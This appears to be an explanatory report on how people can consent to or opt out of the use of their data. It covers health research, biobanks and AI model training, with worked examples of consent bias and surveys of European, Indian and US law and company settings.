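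The UK Biobank withdrawals over insurers and Chinese researchers were much smaller, but they also followed news about who was using the data. More general news about privacy seems to have less effect. After hackers broke into the Australian telecoms company Optus in September 2022, Haas and colleagues saw no sign that participants in Mackenzie's Mission changed their choices. In the week after news of a breach at a health insurer, one person changed five answers, all towards less sharing. Neither breach involved the study's own data.

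A consent system therefore has to cope with very uneven demand. CHRIS received changes from 22 people in about seven years, few enough to handle by hand. A national system may have to process over a million requests in a month, many from people who have never used it before. According to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*, a choice also stays on the system until the patient changes it, even after death.

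### Awareness and use of AI training opt-outs

For AI training, there is more evidence about whether people know they have a choice than about whether they use it. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey from June and July 2024 of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Only 35.8% knew that developers could use their inputs to train models, and 14.1% knew that they could opt out. Another 76.5% weren't sure whether they could.

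In a newer survey, from June 2026, 53% of respondents did not know or were not sure that AI companies use chats for training, according to DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots things they keep from other people*. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in the result. It also asked a different question of a different group than the earlier survey did, so comparing the two can't show whether awareness has risen or fallen.

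Meta's use of public posts in Europe is the closest AI equivalent to the English data scheme. The company announced that it would train on adults' public content on Facebook and Instagram unless they objected. In 2024 it sent two billion notices with a link to the objection form, ABC News reported in *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Meta then delayed the plan and resumed it in 2025. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta describes its approach as more transparent than that of many competitors.

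The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against Meta's use of this data, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany and published the results in *Only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). Most had heard of the plan (27% had not), but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60.

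noyb concludes that fewer than half of users saw Meta's warnings. The survey measured memory, however, and some people may have read a notice and forgotten it. Similarly, if 7% want Meta to use their data, it doesn't follow that the other 93% would object, since some may not care. The survey is still good evidence that silence is a poor guide to support. Under Meta's rule, everyone who does nothing is included, whereas an opt-in might have attracted little more than the 7% who liked the idea.

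Meta does not appear to have published how many Europeans objected, and the number of notices it sent does not show how many did. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warns that an objection affects future training but cannot reverse training that has already happened. A wave of objections like England's would therefore achieve most if it came before training began.

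Some chatbot companies offer a training opt-out, but none of the major developers is known to publish the share of users who have used it. Training was opt-in at Anthropic until September 2025, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), so its figures from before and after that date would be especially useful.

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of people who talk to chatbots for emotional support, provides one of the few measurements of use. Among participants shown a training opt-out, 14% had previously used one in such conversations. That share seems low, since these conversations include some of the most private things people tell a chatbot. Participants found the opt-out technically complex, and they were less willing to use a chatbot with this control than one with a simple option to delete their conversations.

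Users' accounts suggest that design is partly why people don't use the choices they are given. Most of the people interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) did not know that ChatGPT had an opt-out. At the time, turning off training in the settings meant giving up chat history. A separate form let people opt out and keep their history, but the link was in a help article. One interviewee probably would not have filled in the form, assuming that one so hard to find would also be complicated. Six interviewees wanted more granular controls.

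OpenAI has since changed the settings, but complaints about chatbot controls have continued. Users quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) objected that training was on by default, and one had trouble finding the control after OpenAI renamed it "improve the model for everyone". In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments, one person complained that privacy settings went back to their old values after every major app update. People who post complaints are not typical users, so these comments can't show how common the problems are. Settings that revert would be a particularly serious problem because users would believe they had opted out when they hadn't.

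People opt out of AI training for varied reasons. BigCode, an open research project, let software developers check whether its training dataset included their code and ask for it to be removed. It asked those who requested removal for their reasons. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) records that some thought it unfair to use their code without payment, while others thought their code was too poor to be worth learning from.

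The largest body of evidence on AI opt-outs concerns websites, not individuals. Site owners can publish instructions asking crawlers not to collect their pages for AI training, and the companies that host or build websites often write these instructions for them. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. When a company switched the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves.

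Owners who care about AI training might choose different website companies from those who don't, so the default may not explain the whole gap. But in one case Lawenda could see when the default changed. Shoptet, a Czech company that runs online shops for small traders, appears to have added the opt-out in a single update in August or September 2026. Archived copies of 25 shops show that 23 of them gained it within those few weeks, so the shopkeepers probably didn't each decide to add it.

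## What does individual control cost research, and what would it cost AI models?

When people refuse to share their data, researchers have fewer records and their results become less precise, though a large study's results are usually still precise enough. It is more serious if the people who refuse differ from those who agree, because the results are then wrong in a particular direction. Researchers call this consent bias.

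### How refusals distort a result

Suppose a health service wants to know how many of its arthritis patients have a severe form of the disease. It asks 1,000 patients for permission to use their records. Of these, 800 have mild arthritis, and 90% of them agree. The other 200 have severe arthritis, and only 60% of them agree, perhaps because they are too unwell to deal with another form.

| | Mild | Severe | Share with severe arthritis |
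|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Patients who agree | 720 | 120 | 14.3% |
| Patients who refuse | 80 | 80 | 50% |

From the records it is allowed to use, the health service would conclude that about 14% of patients have severe arthritis, when the true figure is 20%. Asking 100,000 patients would not correct this error if they refused in the same proportions. But if 16% of each group had refused, the estimate would have been 20%.

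The size of the error depends on how many people refuse and how different they are:

error = share who refuse × (rate among refusers − rate among those who agree)

Here, 16% refused, and severe arthritis was 35.7 percentage points more common among them, so the estimate is 5.7 points too low.

*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of 15 studies on the reuse of health records, reports the same problem in a New Zealand breast cancer register. About 10% of patients with invasive cancer did not consent to join the register. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of these patients, compared with 3% of those who consented. The true rate was therefore about 4%, and the register would have missed about a third of the patients whose cancer had spread.

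Some of these patients were never asked for consent. The register's data doesn't distinguish them from patients who declined, and doctors may have been reluctant to raise the subject with people who were very ill.

### Opt-in and opt-out compared

The clearest comparison in the review is a randomised trial in South Australia. Researchers wanted to link children's vaccination records to their hospital records to look for side effects. They wrote to 564 mothers asking them to opt in and to 565 others giving them the chance to opt out. They obtained consent for 21% of the first group and 95.6% of the second.

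The mothers who opted in were older, better educated and better paid than those who did not. The opt-out group showed no significant differences of this kind, but only 25 mothers had opted out, too few for a statistical test to detect much.

Even if those 25 were very unusual, leaving them out would barely affect the results. Suppose a side effect is ten percentage points more common among the children whose records are missing than among the rest. The opt-in estimate would be wrong by almost eight points, and the opt-out estimate by less than half a point. In practice, the difference between missing and included children might be larger under the opt-out, because people who take the trouble to refuse may be more unusual than people who don't answer a letter.

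Opt-in sometimes does better. In the 13 studies that used only an opt-in, an average of 84% of people agreed, although individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%. Three large studies account for more than four-fifths of the people included in that average, and in all three, staff asked in person or by phone. Opt-in requests sent by post had an average consent rate of 56.5%. As in Mackenzie's Mission, people were more likely to respond when staff asked them directly, but asking this way takes staff time.

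The wording of the request may matter too. When researchers asked for broad consent, 90% of people agreed, compared with 79% when they asked about a specific study. These figures come from studies of different patients, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

It is hard to predict who will be missing. In a British study of anaemia, older patients and patients from deprived areas were less likely to consent. In the Australian trial, younger mothers were less likely to opt in. Pacific women were missing from the New Zealand register more often than women of European descent (14.4% against 9.9%). de Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in tend to be healthier, but this rests mainly on the New Zealand register and a Dutch study of an epilepsy drug. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction. They need information about the missing people, who may have declined to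 share it.

The review is good evidence that an opt-in can produce an unrepresentative sample. Only two of the 15 studies tested an opt-out, and none used dynamic consent, so the review can't show whether letting people revise their choices later makes the sample more or less representative.

### What withdrawal does to research

Withdrawal can also make a result harder to reproduce. Suppose a team publishes a finding from 4,000 records, and two years later another team requests the same dataset to check it. If 40 people have withdrawn, the second team's numbers will not match exactly. The difference will usually be trivial, but the team can't immediately tell whether the withdrawals or a mistake in the original analysis caused it.

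The data custodian could keep an untouched copy for such checks, but it would then hold data from people who had withdrawn consent. A milder solution is to number each version of the dataset and publish how many people have withdrawn since the last one. The second team could then check whether 40 missing records could explain the difference.

Losing a single donor matters more in laboratory research that depends on a few people's cells. Brain organoids are small three-dimensional pieces of neural tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, often to study how a donor's genes affect brain development. They usually make the stem cells from donated skin, blood or urine. Making them is slow and expensive, so laboratories share the resulting cell lines widely.

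Cohn, Doerr and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, report the conclusions of a working group of 11 scholars, including ethicists, geneticists and stem cell researchers. The group considered dynamic consent and decided not to recommend it widely, for four reasons:

- The evidence for its benefits was not yet strong enough.
- It would cost money to introduce.
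- Unpredictable withdrawals and changes of preference would disrupt research.
- Researchers would probably avoid cell lines that came with dynamic consent.

The last reason is something the group predicted but had not observed. If the prediction is right, the donors who asked for the most control would contribute the least to research, and scientists would learn less about any unusual genes those donors carried.

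The group also discussed granular consent, which some laboratories already offer through tick boxes that let donors refuse specific uses, such as transplanting their cells into animals. All seven members of a separate panel of research participants and caregivers wanted this to be standard practice. The working group could not agree. Some members thought it would let people contribute who would otherwise refuse. Others worried that restrictions would make samples less useful and would be hard to enforce once a cell line had passed through several laboratories. Even good tracking cannot bring back cells that other laboratories already have, but the group did agree that any restriction should stay with the cell line in a standard, trackable form, and that offering choices without such tracking is misleading.

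Members also disagreed about whether consent should expire, for example after five years or when a child donor turns 18. Some objected that researchers would lose the donors who are hardest to reach, such as people who move often because they are short of money. An expiry rule meant to strengthen individual control could therefore cause consent bias even if no donor refused.

### The reply from CHRIS

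Mascalzoni and colleagues on the CHRIS team had answered similar objections three years earlier. They argue that critics misunderstand how dynamic consent works in practice, because participants choose within limits the study sets. Like Kaye and colleagues, they also expect that giving participants choices will help a study keep them.

Their figures support them, at least for CHRIS, where nearly everyone agreed to outside sharing. Leaving out the 1.4% who refused sharing through databases could not change any percentage by more than about 1.4 points, even if they were completely different from everyone else.

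The platform also had practical benefits. When COVID-19 interrupted the study's follow-up visits, the team used it to quickly contact more than 4,000 people and start a new study online. A film explaining the research had earlier cut each staff explanation from about 20 minutes to five.

This is strong evidence that one well-run study lost very little data, but weaker evidence about brain organoids, where a single withdrawal can matter much more. CHRIS also recruited in one valley, with staff who spoke the local dialect, and did not let people refuse particular research topics. Its figures leave out anyone who did not enrol because they disliked the conditions.

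There is little evidence on whether dynamic consent saves money or adds to costs. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues report on a workshop whose members included people who had built dynamic consent platforms. They describe the approach as relatively easy to set up and maintain and, like Kaye and colleagues, expect it to save money. A legal and technical review, *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (2026), lists implementation cost among the problems still to be solved. Neither the workshop paper nor the review measured what a platform costs to run.

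Broad consent also carries financial risks. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues cite the Swedish biobank LifeGene, which had already recruited many participants when the national data protection authority suspended its activities. The authority thought that broad consent did not describe the research well enough. A platform that can ask people for new permission would help protect projects against such decisions.

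### A compromise in European law

The European Union adopted the European Health Data Space regulation in February 2025. It sets common rules for the secondary use of health data, which is use for something other than the data's original purpose, such as research on hospital records. From 26 March 2029, hospitals, biobanks and other holders must supply data when a national health data access body grants a permit. This requirement extends to genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts in 2031. Researchers will work in secure computing environments, without patients' names, and may take out only non-personal data.

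The regulation allows this use without individual consent. Member states may no longer require consent themselves, although they can set stricter safeguards for some kinds of data, including genetic and biobank data. People instead have a right to opt out at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. The regulation's preamble presents this as a balance between researchers' need for "exhaustive and representative datasets" and people's control over sensitive information.

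Drug companies and health organisations objected even to an opt-out, warning that it could cause "scientific damage", according to Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*. The negotiations ended with an opt-out in every member state, with room for national exceptions, according to a summary by the Council of the EU.

A country that wants to use data from people who have opted out must pass a law allowing it, and the final text sets these conditions:

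- The applicant is a public body with public health tasks, or an organisation carrying out such tasks or working for a public authority.
- It needs the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics, or research that serves an important public interest.
- It cannot get the data by other means in a timely and effective way.
- It justifies the exception in its application.

The preamble gives research on rare diseases as an example. An opt-out could do the most damage there, because a few refusals may remove a large share of all known patients. A drug company could not use the exception for its own study, but might be able to if a public authority commissioned the work.

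An opt-out applies only to permits granted afterwards. If a company receives a permit on Monday and a patient opts out on Tuesday, the company may keep using that patient's data until the permit ends. A permit can last up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once for up to ten more. The rule on extensions does not mention people who have opted out in the meantime.

This protects research from the disruption that worried the organoid group, because a dataset stays the same while a project runs, but a patient's refusal may take many years to have its full effect. Reproducibility is still a problem after the project ends. The access body must delete the dataset within six months of the permit's expiry, although it may keep the instructions for rebuilding it. A dataset rebuilt under a new permit would normally leave out anyone who had since opted out.

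The opt-out is also limited to data in which someone can identify the patient. Data holders do not have to keep names or other identifiers they no longer need just to honour opt-outs.

The regulation permits the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems, as part of scientific research in health or care. This research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A company could seek a permit to train a tool that detects tumours, but a permit to train a general chatbot would be hard to justify. The regulation also bans using the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums.

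Under these rules, a patient who dislikes algorithm training can opt out of secondary use as a whole, but has no European right to refuse only the training. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding guide for the bodies that will run the system, says individual countries may offer finer choices. It adds that a choice made in one country does not automatically apply in another, so someone treated in two countries may need to opt out in both.

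### What a language model loses

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a language model when its developer leaves out websites that have opted out of crawling. They took FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of web pages, and removed the pages of every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. Each had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

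The two models did equally well on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The model trained with the opted-out pages averaged 42.5, and the model trained without them averaged 42.8. The difference is probably noise, because excluding one particular test would put the first model ahead by about the same amount.

Fan and colleagues next removed 1,158 news publishers from the reduced corpus to test the effect of the whole news industry opting out. This took away another 4% of the text, and the model's average score was 42.6. Its performance did not drop even on questions about politics and recent events.

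One reason is that the same material remained on other sites. Before the researchers removed the opted-out pages, 0.354% of documents in the corpus shared a long passage with a *New York Times* article. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, often because another site had republished the article. The small effect of honouring opt-outs is therefore partly a sign that the opt-outs did not remove everything they were meant to. If another site had copied Ruth's forum post about her arthritis, the model could still learn from it after the forum opted out.

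The opt-outs slightly reduced memorisation. The model trained on the reduced corpus reproduced less of the newspaper's text word for word and answered fewer questions about facts in the articles (27.5% against 28.9%).

Losses were larger in particular subjects. The model trained on the reduced corpus did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead it. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 100 billion more tokens after it had trained on 1.6 trillion without opted-out sites. Adding opted-out medical sites at this stage raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news or science sites brought no consistent gain. In a shorter version of the experiment, the medical sites did not improve the biomedical score, so the effect is plausible but not yet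 well established.

These models are very small by current standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger ones. Lawenda's study of central European sites suggests that a single website company can opt thousands of sites out by changing a default, so the amount of missing text may also grow.

The experiment also tested opt-outs by websites, not individuals. After the researchers removed the opted-out sites, personal blogs made up a larger share of the corpus, because those sites mostly belonged to publishers and other large organisations. Choices by individuals would remove different material, such as forum posts and chatbot conversations. If 5% of people opted out and their writing was typical, developers would probably lose little. Under an opt-in, developers might lose most of the personal writing they now use, and researchers can't predict the effect of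 that from the 8% cut tested here.

### Who would notice the loss

An average score can hide a serious loss for a small group. Suppose 1% of a test's questions concern a rare disease, and a model's score on them falls from 60% to 30% because patients have removed their accounts of living with it. The overall score would fall by only 0.3 points, as small as the difference between the models in the first experiment. The general tests therefore show that developers can honour website opt-outs without making a model less capable overall, but they can't rule out that the model becomes much less useful to some people.

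The comparison with a biased medical sample only partly holds. In the arthritis example, the health service wanted to estimate one number for a known group of patients, and the missing records shifted the estimate. A general-purpose language model has no such group to represent. Even without opt-outs, its corpus is not a fair sample of humanity, because some people write far more online than others and developers filter what they collect. Opt-outs could make the corpus more or less balanced.

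Language is also more repetitive than medical records. If Ruth's post is missing, a model can learn the same words and most of the same facts about arthritis from thousands of other posts. But a researcher cannot learn from other patients' records whether Ruth's arthritis is severe.

The comparison is much closer for a model that makes predictions about patients. An algorithm trained on the 840 consenting patients in the arthritis example would learn that about 14% of cases are severe. It would tend to underestimate the risk for new patients, unless its developer knew the true rate from another source and used it to correct the model.

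The effect of opt-outs on AI models is also closer to their effect on health research when few people write about a subject, such as a rare disease or a small language. If half the writers opt out, there may be no other text to replace theirs. The model would then give worse answers to everyone the subject concerns, including people who were happy to share their data. Developers can test models on such subjects separately and ask or pay willing people to help fill any gaps they find.

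## What say do people now have over AI training on their data?

Europeans can usually object to AI training on their data, but companies rarely have to ask first. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation use personal data only if it has a legal basis. Consent is one of six legal bases, so guides to opting out are wrong when they say European law always requires it. AI developers mostly rely on another, legitimate interest, as UK Biobank does for part of its work. The UK kept these legal bases when it left the EU.

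### Withdrawing consent and objecting

Suppose an AI company wants to train a model on Ruth's chatbot conversations. If it relies on consent, it has to ask her and wait for a clear yes. If it relies on legitimate interest, it has to weigh its interest against hers and tell her about the training, but it can start without an answer. Her rights also differ if she later wants it to stop:

| | Consent | Legitimate interest |
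|---|---|---|
| If Ruth does nothing | The company may not train on her data | The company may train on her data |
| How she stops it | She withdraws, without giving a reason | She objects, for reasons to do with her own situation |
| Whether the company can refuse | No | Yes, if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh her interests |
| Training that has already happened | Remains lawful | Remains lawful if the company weighed the interests properly |
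| Data still in the company's files | The company must delete it unless it has another legal basis | The company must delete it if the objection succeeds |

Under the GDPR, the right to object is the weaker right. It is absolute only for direct marketing, where a company must stop as soon as someone objects. For AI training, Ruth may have to give her reasons, and the company may refuse. Many companies do more than the GDPR strictly requires by offering a simple opt-out that doesn't ask for a reason.

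Neither right automatically undoes earlier training. If the company trained a model in March and Ruth withdraws or objects in April, the company normally has to remove her conversations from the next model's training data. It is unclear whether it must also retrain the March model, and regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Withdrawing from a biobank doesn't undo finished studies either, but biobanks ask people before they start, whereas an AI company relying on legitimate interest may have trained its model before Ruth hears about it.

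### How a company justifies training without consent

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out its view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI training, but only if a company passes a three-step test, which Euronews (2024) summarises:

1. The company identifies a legitimate interest. The EDPB's examples include building a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraud.
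2. It shows that it needs the personal data. It fails this step if it could reach the same goal just as well in a less intrusive way.
3. It checks that people's interests and fundamental rights do not outweigh its own.

A company that would fail the third step can add safeguards to help it pass. One safeguard in the Opinion is an unconditional opt-out, offered from the outset. Another is a reasonable delay between collecting the data and using it, to give people time to object. Together, these would give people something close to a biobank's opt-out, but the EDPB presents them as optional.

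The Opinion left national regulators to decide case by case whether a particular company's training is allowed. If a model was trained unlawfully, a regulator can order the company to delete the dataset or even the model, but the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using it. Some reports made the Opinion sound more absolute, such as a Euronews article which said that companies may not deploy models developed with illegally processed data.

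Courts have begun to apply the same test. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta training on public posts. The court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

### Posts that a crawler copies

Ruth's forum post about her arthritis is a harder case than her chatbot conversations, because the company that copies it can't contact her through an account. The EDPB addressed such cases in July 2026 in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft for public comment. The guidelines cover private companies that scrape other people's websites or reuse a dataset that someone else has scraped.

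The EDPB thinks consent will "most probably" not work for scraping, since developers have no direct relationship with the people concerned and could not ask each of them. It does not treat publication as consent either, so if Ruth posts on an open forum, she has not consented to AI training, even if the forum does nothing to keep crawlers out. The developer needs another legal basis, usually legitimate interest.

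Whether it passes the test depends partly on what Ruth could reasonably expect. The EDPB compares two platforms. Users of the first, which is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and warns that it may happen, can reasonably expect AI developers to copy their posts. Users of the second, which blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training on their data, cannot. The forum's owner, or the company that hosts it, therefore influences whether a developer may use Ruth's post, although she might have chosen differently.

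Two other examples show how much a developer's own conduct matters. A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without any extra protection against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company building a text generator would generally pass the balancing test if it did all of the following:

- used only freely accessible sources that people had clearly made public;
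- left out material protected by copyright, unless the owners had not objected to text and data mining;
- limited memorisation and problematic outputs;
- listed its sources and helped people exercise their rights.

To object in time, Ruth also has to know about the training. The EDPB would not always require a developer to contact her. If a company collects posts going back 20 years from thousands or millions of people, without names or other direct identifiers, it can publish a notice on its website instead. If it collects posts from a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it can see, it has to inform each of them. The distinction is sensible, but most people whose posts are in a web-scale corpus will probably never read the notice.

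The EDPB suggests that developers could let people object before any data is collected, which is again a voluntary safeguard. Ruth would give a developer her forum username to be put on an opt-out list. Under the GDPR, companies that can't tell whose data they hold can decline requests for access or deletion until the person supplies enough information to identify herself, so Ruth might have to disclose more about herself to get an anonymous post deleted.

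The EDPB admits that people may struggle to keep their data away from scrapers and that nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model. These difficulties count against the developer in the balancing test. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, welcomes these admissions but argues that the EDPB has not always adjusted its requirements to match. For example, a developer remains fully accountable for complying with the GDPR even when it can't determine exactly whose data it has collected.

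### Health data and other special categories

Ruth's post is also about her health, which makes it special category data. Under the GDPR, using such data requires an exception as well as the ordinary legal basis. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. The second might apply to Ruth's post if she wrote it under her own name on an open forum, but not if her brother had written about her arthritis. A crawler collects both kinds of post and often can't distinguish them.

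To deal with this, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines, which index a lot of sensitive information incidentally. The court held that the prohibition applied to a search engine's operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so the operator did not have to vet every page in advance.

The EDPB thinks this reasoning can sometimes protect AI developers too. The developer's activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. It must have collected the sensitive data incidentally, despite measures to avoid it, and must have been unable to determine reliably what it was collecting. It would then have continuing duties:

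- Before collection, it filters out sensitive data and excludes sites likely to contain it.
- After collection, it deletes any it finds, and any that a person plausibly identifies as sensitive data about them.
- During development, it tests whether people can extract such data from the model, and filters the model's outputs.
- After release, it monitors outputs and blocks any sensitive data that still appears.

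A person who finds their health data in a corpus would therefore have a stronger case than someone objecting to the use of ordinary data. They would need to make a plausible request, and the developer could not refuse it on the grounds that its commercial interests were more important. However, the immediate remedy for data the model has already learned is a filter. The EDPB asks developers to consider machine unlearning in the longer term, if the technology becomes good enough.

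The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

### The plan to write AI training into the GDPR

EU lawmakers are also considering a change to the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would add a GDPR article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

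In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed that legitimate interest could apply but thought the proposed article unnecessary, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. In April, member states opposed the article in a draft, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A May draft also left it out, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes. But on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position that restored the article, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

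Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's version, now called Article 88bis, would let a company process personal data without consent to develop or run an AI system, on the basis of legitimate interest. The company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, as that legal basis already requires. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis.

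The Council would also create an exception for special category data that remains in training material. A company could not collect such data deliberately, and would have to delete any it found. If deletion was technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This resembles the EDPB's approach, but companies could rely on an express exception instead of an analogy with search engines.

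The privacy group noyb strongly opposes the plan, which its *AI* (2026) calls "digital expropriation". The group argues that companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over people's rights. It points out that the article would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, and data they posted decades ago. It also dismisses the promised safeguards because the GDPR already contains them.

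noyb is right that repeating existing duties adds little protection. Its claim that AI processing would "automatically" be lawful is harder to square with the balancing test, which Cornelißen expects to remain. The practical effect would depend on how regulators and courts applied the new article. If they read it as a sign that lawmakers had already judged AI training to be acceptable, few people's interests would outweigh a company's. If they saw it only as a clarification, little would change from the position in Opinion 28/2024.

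The Council's draft would give people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The Council's draft refers instead to the existing right, which a company can override if its grounds are compelling enough.

Supporters make legal and economic arguments. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, welcomed the Commission's proposals because they would bring more legal certainty where companies have found the rules hard to apply. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, whose government chaired the Council's negotiations, expects the package to cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, one of two MEPs leading the European Parliament's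 work on the package, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. noyb replies that the largest American companies would gain most, because they already hold the most data.

*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports Salla's view along with objections from several governments. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real personal data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Marina Kaljurand, Salla's counterpart on the file, doubts that weakening fundamental rights can make Europe more competitive.

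*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Germany was not necessarily voting for stronger privacy, because its government had pushed to exempt some companies and other groups from the GDPR altogether.

None of this is law yet. As of early October, Salla and Kaljurand were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members. Parliament must settle its position, which it expects to do in February 2027, before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission.

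### Private messages

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have created a new source of training data. Someone who connects an agent to their email gives it access to messages from friends, relatives and colleagues. If Ruth writes to her brother about her medication, she may not know that his agent can read the message, and she can't opt out through his account settings.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission took up this problem in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December. The commission is the lead EU regulator for many global technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. The statement says that several companies, which it does not name, had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. After discussions with the commission, they committed not to do so.

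The Data Protection Commission considers training on private communications a serious intrusion on users and non-users, and a breach of the GDPR. It says companies may train on special category data only if they comply fully with the GDPR. Several companies have committed not to use such data, and talks with the regulator continue.

For private messages, these commitments protect people better than an opt-out would. Ruth does not have to know that her brother uses an agent, or persuade him to change a setting, but she has to trust the companies to keep their word. The regulator has promised to check that they do and to take further action if necessary. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of the training that companies still carry out, and encouraged them to look up each company's policy.

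### India starts from consent

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 normally requires an organisation to get a person's consent, which must be specific to a stated purpose and given through a clear action. The person can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and the organisation must then stop using the data within a reasonable time and usually delete it. The Act allows some uses without consent, such as responding to a medical emergency, but it has no general equivalent of legitimate interest. Under rules that the government published in November 2025, most of these duties were due to take effect in May 2027.

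A chatbot company that wanted to train on Indian users' conversations would generally have to ask for their consent, and it could not treat silence as agreement. This looks much closer to the consent that biobanks ask for.

However, the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. It gives the example of someone who shares personal data on social media while blogging about their views. If Ruth lived in India and posted about her arthritis on an open forum, an AI developer could copy the post without her consent, and the Act would give her no right to object or have it deleted. In Europe, the same post would remain personal data, and she could at least object.

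The exemption depends on who published the information. It would not cover her brother's post about her arthritis, unless he had a legal duty to publish it. A crawler copying millions of pages cannot reliably check this, so developers may have trouble staying within the exemption even if they want to. The Act also exempts some research and statistical work that meets government standards, if the organisation does not use the data to make decisions about particular people. It is unclear how far commercial AI training could qualify.

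A consent-based law can therefore give people more control over their chatbot conversations but less over their public posts. For the open web, which has supplied much of the text used to train language models, what the law covers may matter more than whether it is based on consent.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so people's rights depend on the state they live in, the type of data and what a company has promised. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises or quietly changes its terms to allow new uses of data it already has. This protects people from deception but doesn't give them a general right to refuse AI training.

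California goes further than most states. Its privacy law lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them. An amendment in force since January 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist in many formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. The right to delete can therefore apply to a trained model as well as a database.

If Ruth lived in California, she could use this right for what she had told a chatbot about her medication. If the model could reproduce those details, she could argue that deleting the chat log was not enough. But the law does not specify how a company should remove information from a model, and it makes exceptions, such as for some internal uses that customers would expect.

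Ruth's forum post would probably fall outside the right because the developer collected it from a website rather than from her, and because the law generally excludes information that a person has made public. As in India, people have the least control over the data that crawlers can copy most easily.

### What the companies' own controls do

In practice, many people depend on the settings that AI companies provide. Companies change these settings often, so the details below, which date from late 2025, may not match current terms. The details cover consumer accounts; the main developers did not train on business customers' data by default.

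| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Improve the model for everyone" switch | Switch to allow training on chats | "Keep Activity" switch | Objection form in Europe |
| Default | On | Users had to choose, but the switch was preset to on | On for adults | Training on adults' public posts and their chats with Meta AI |
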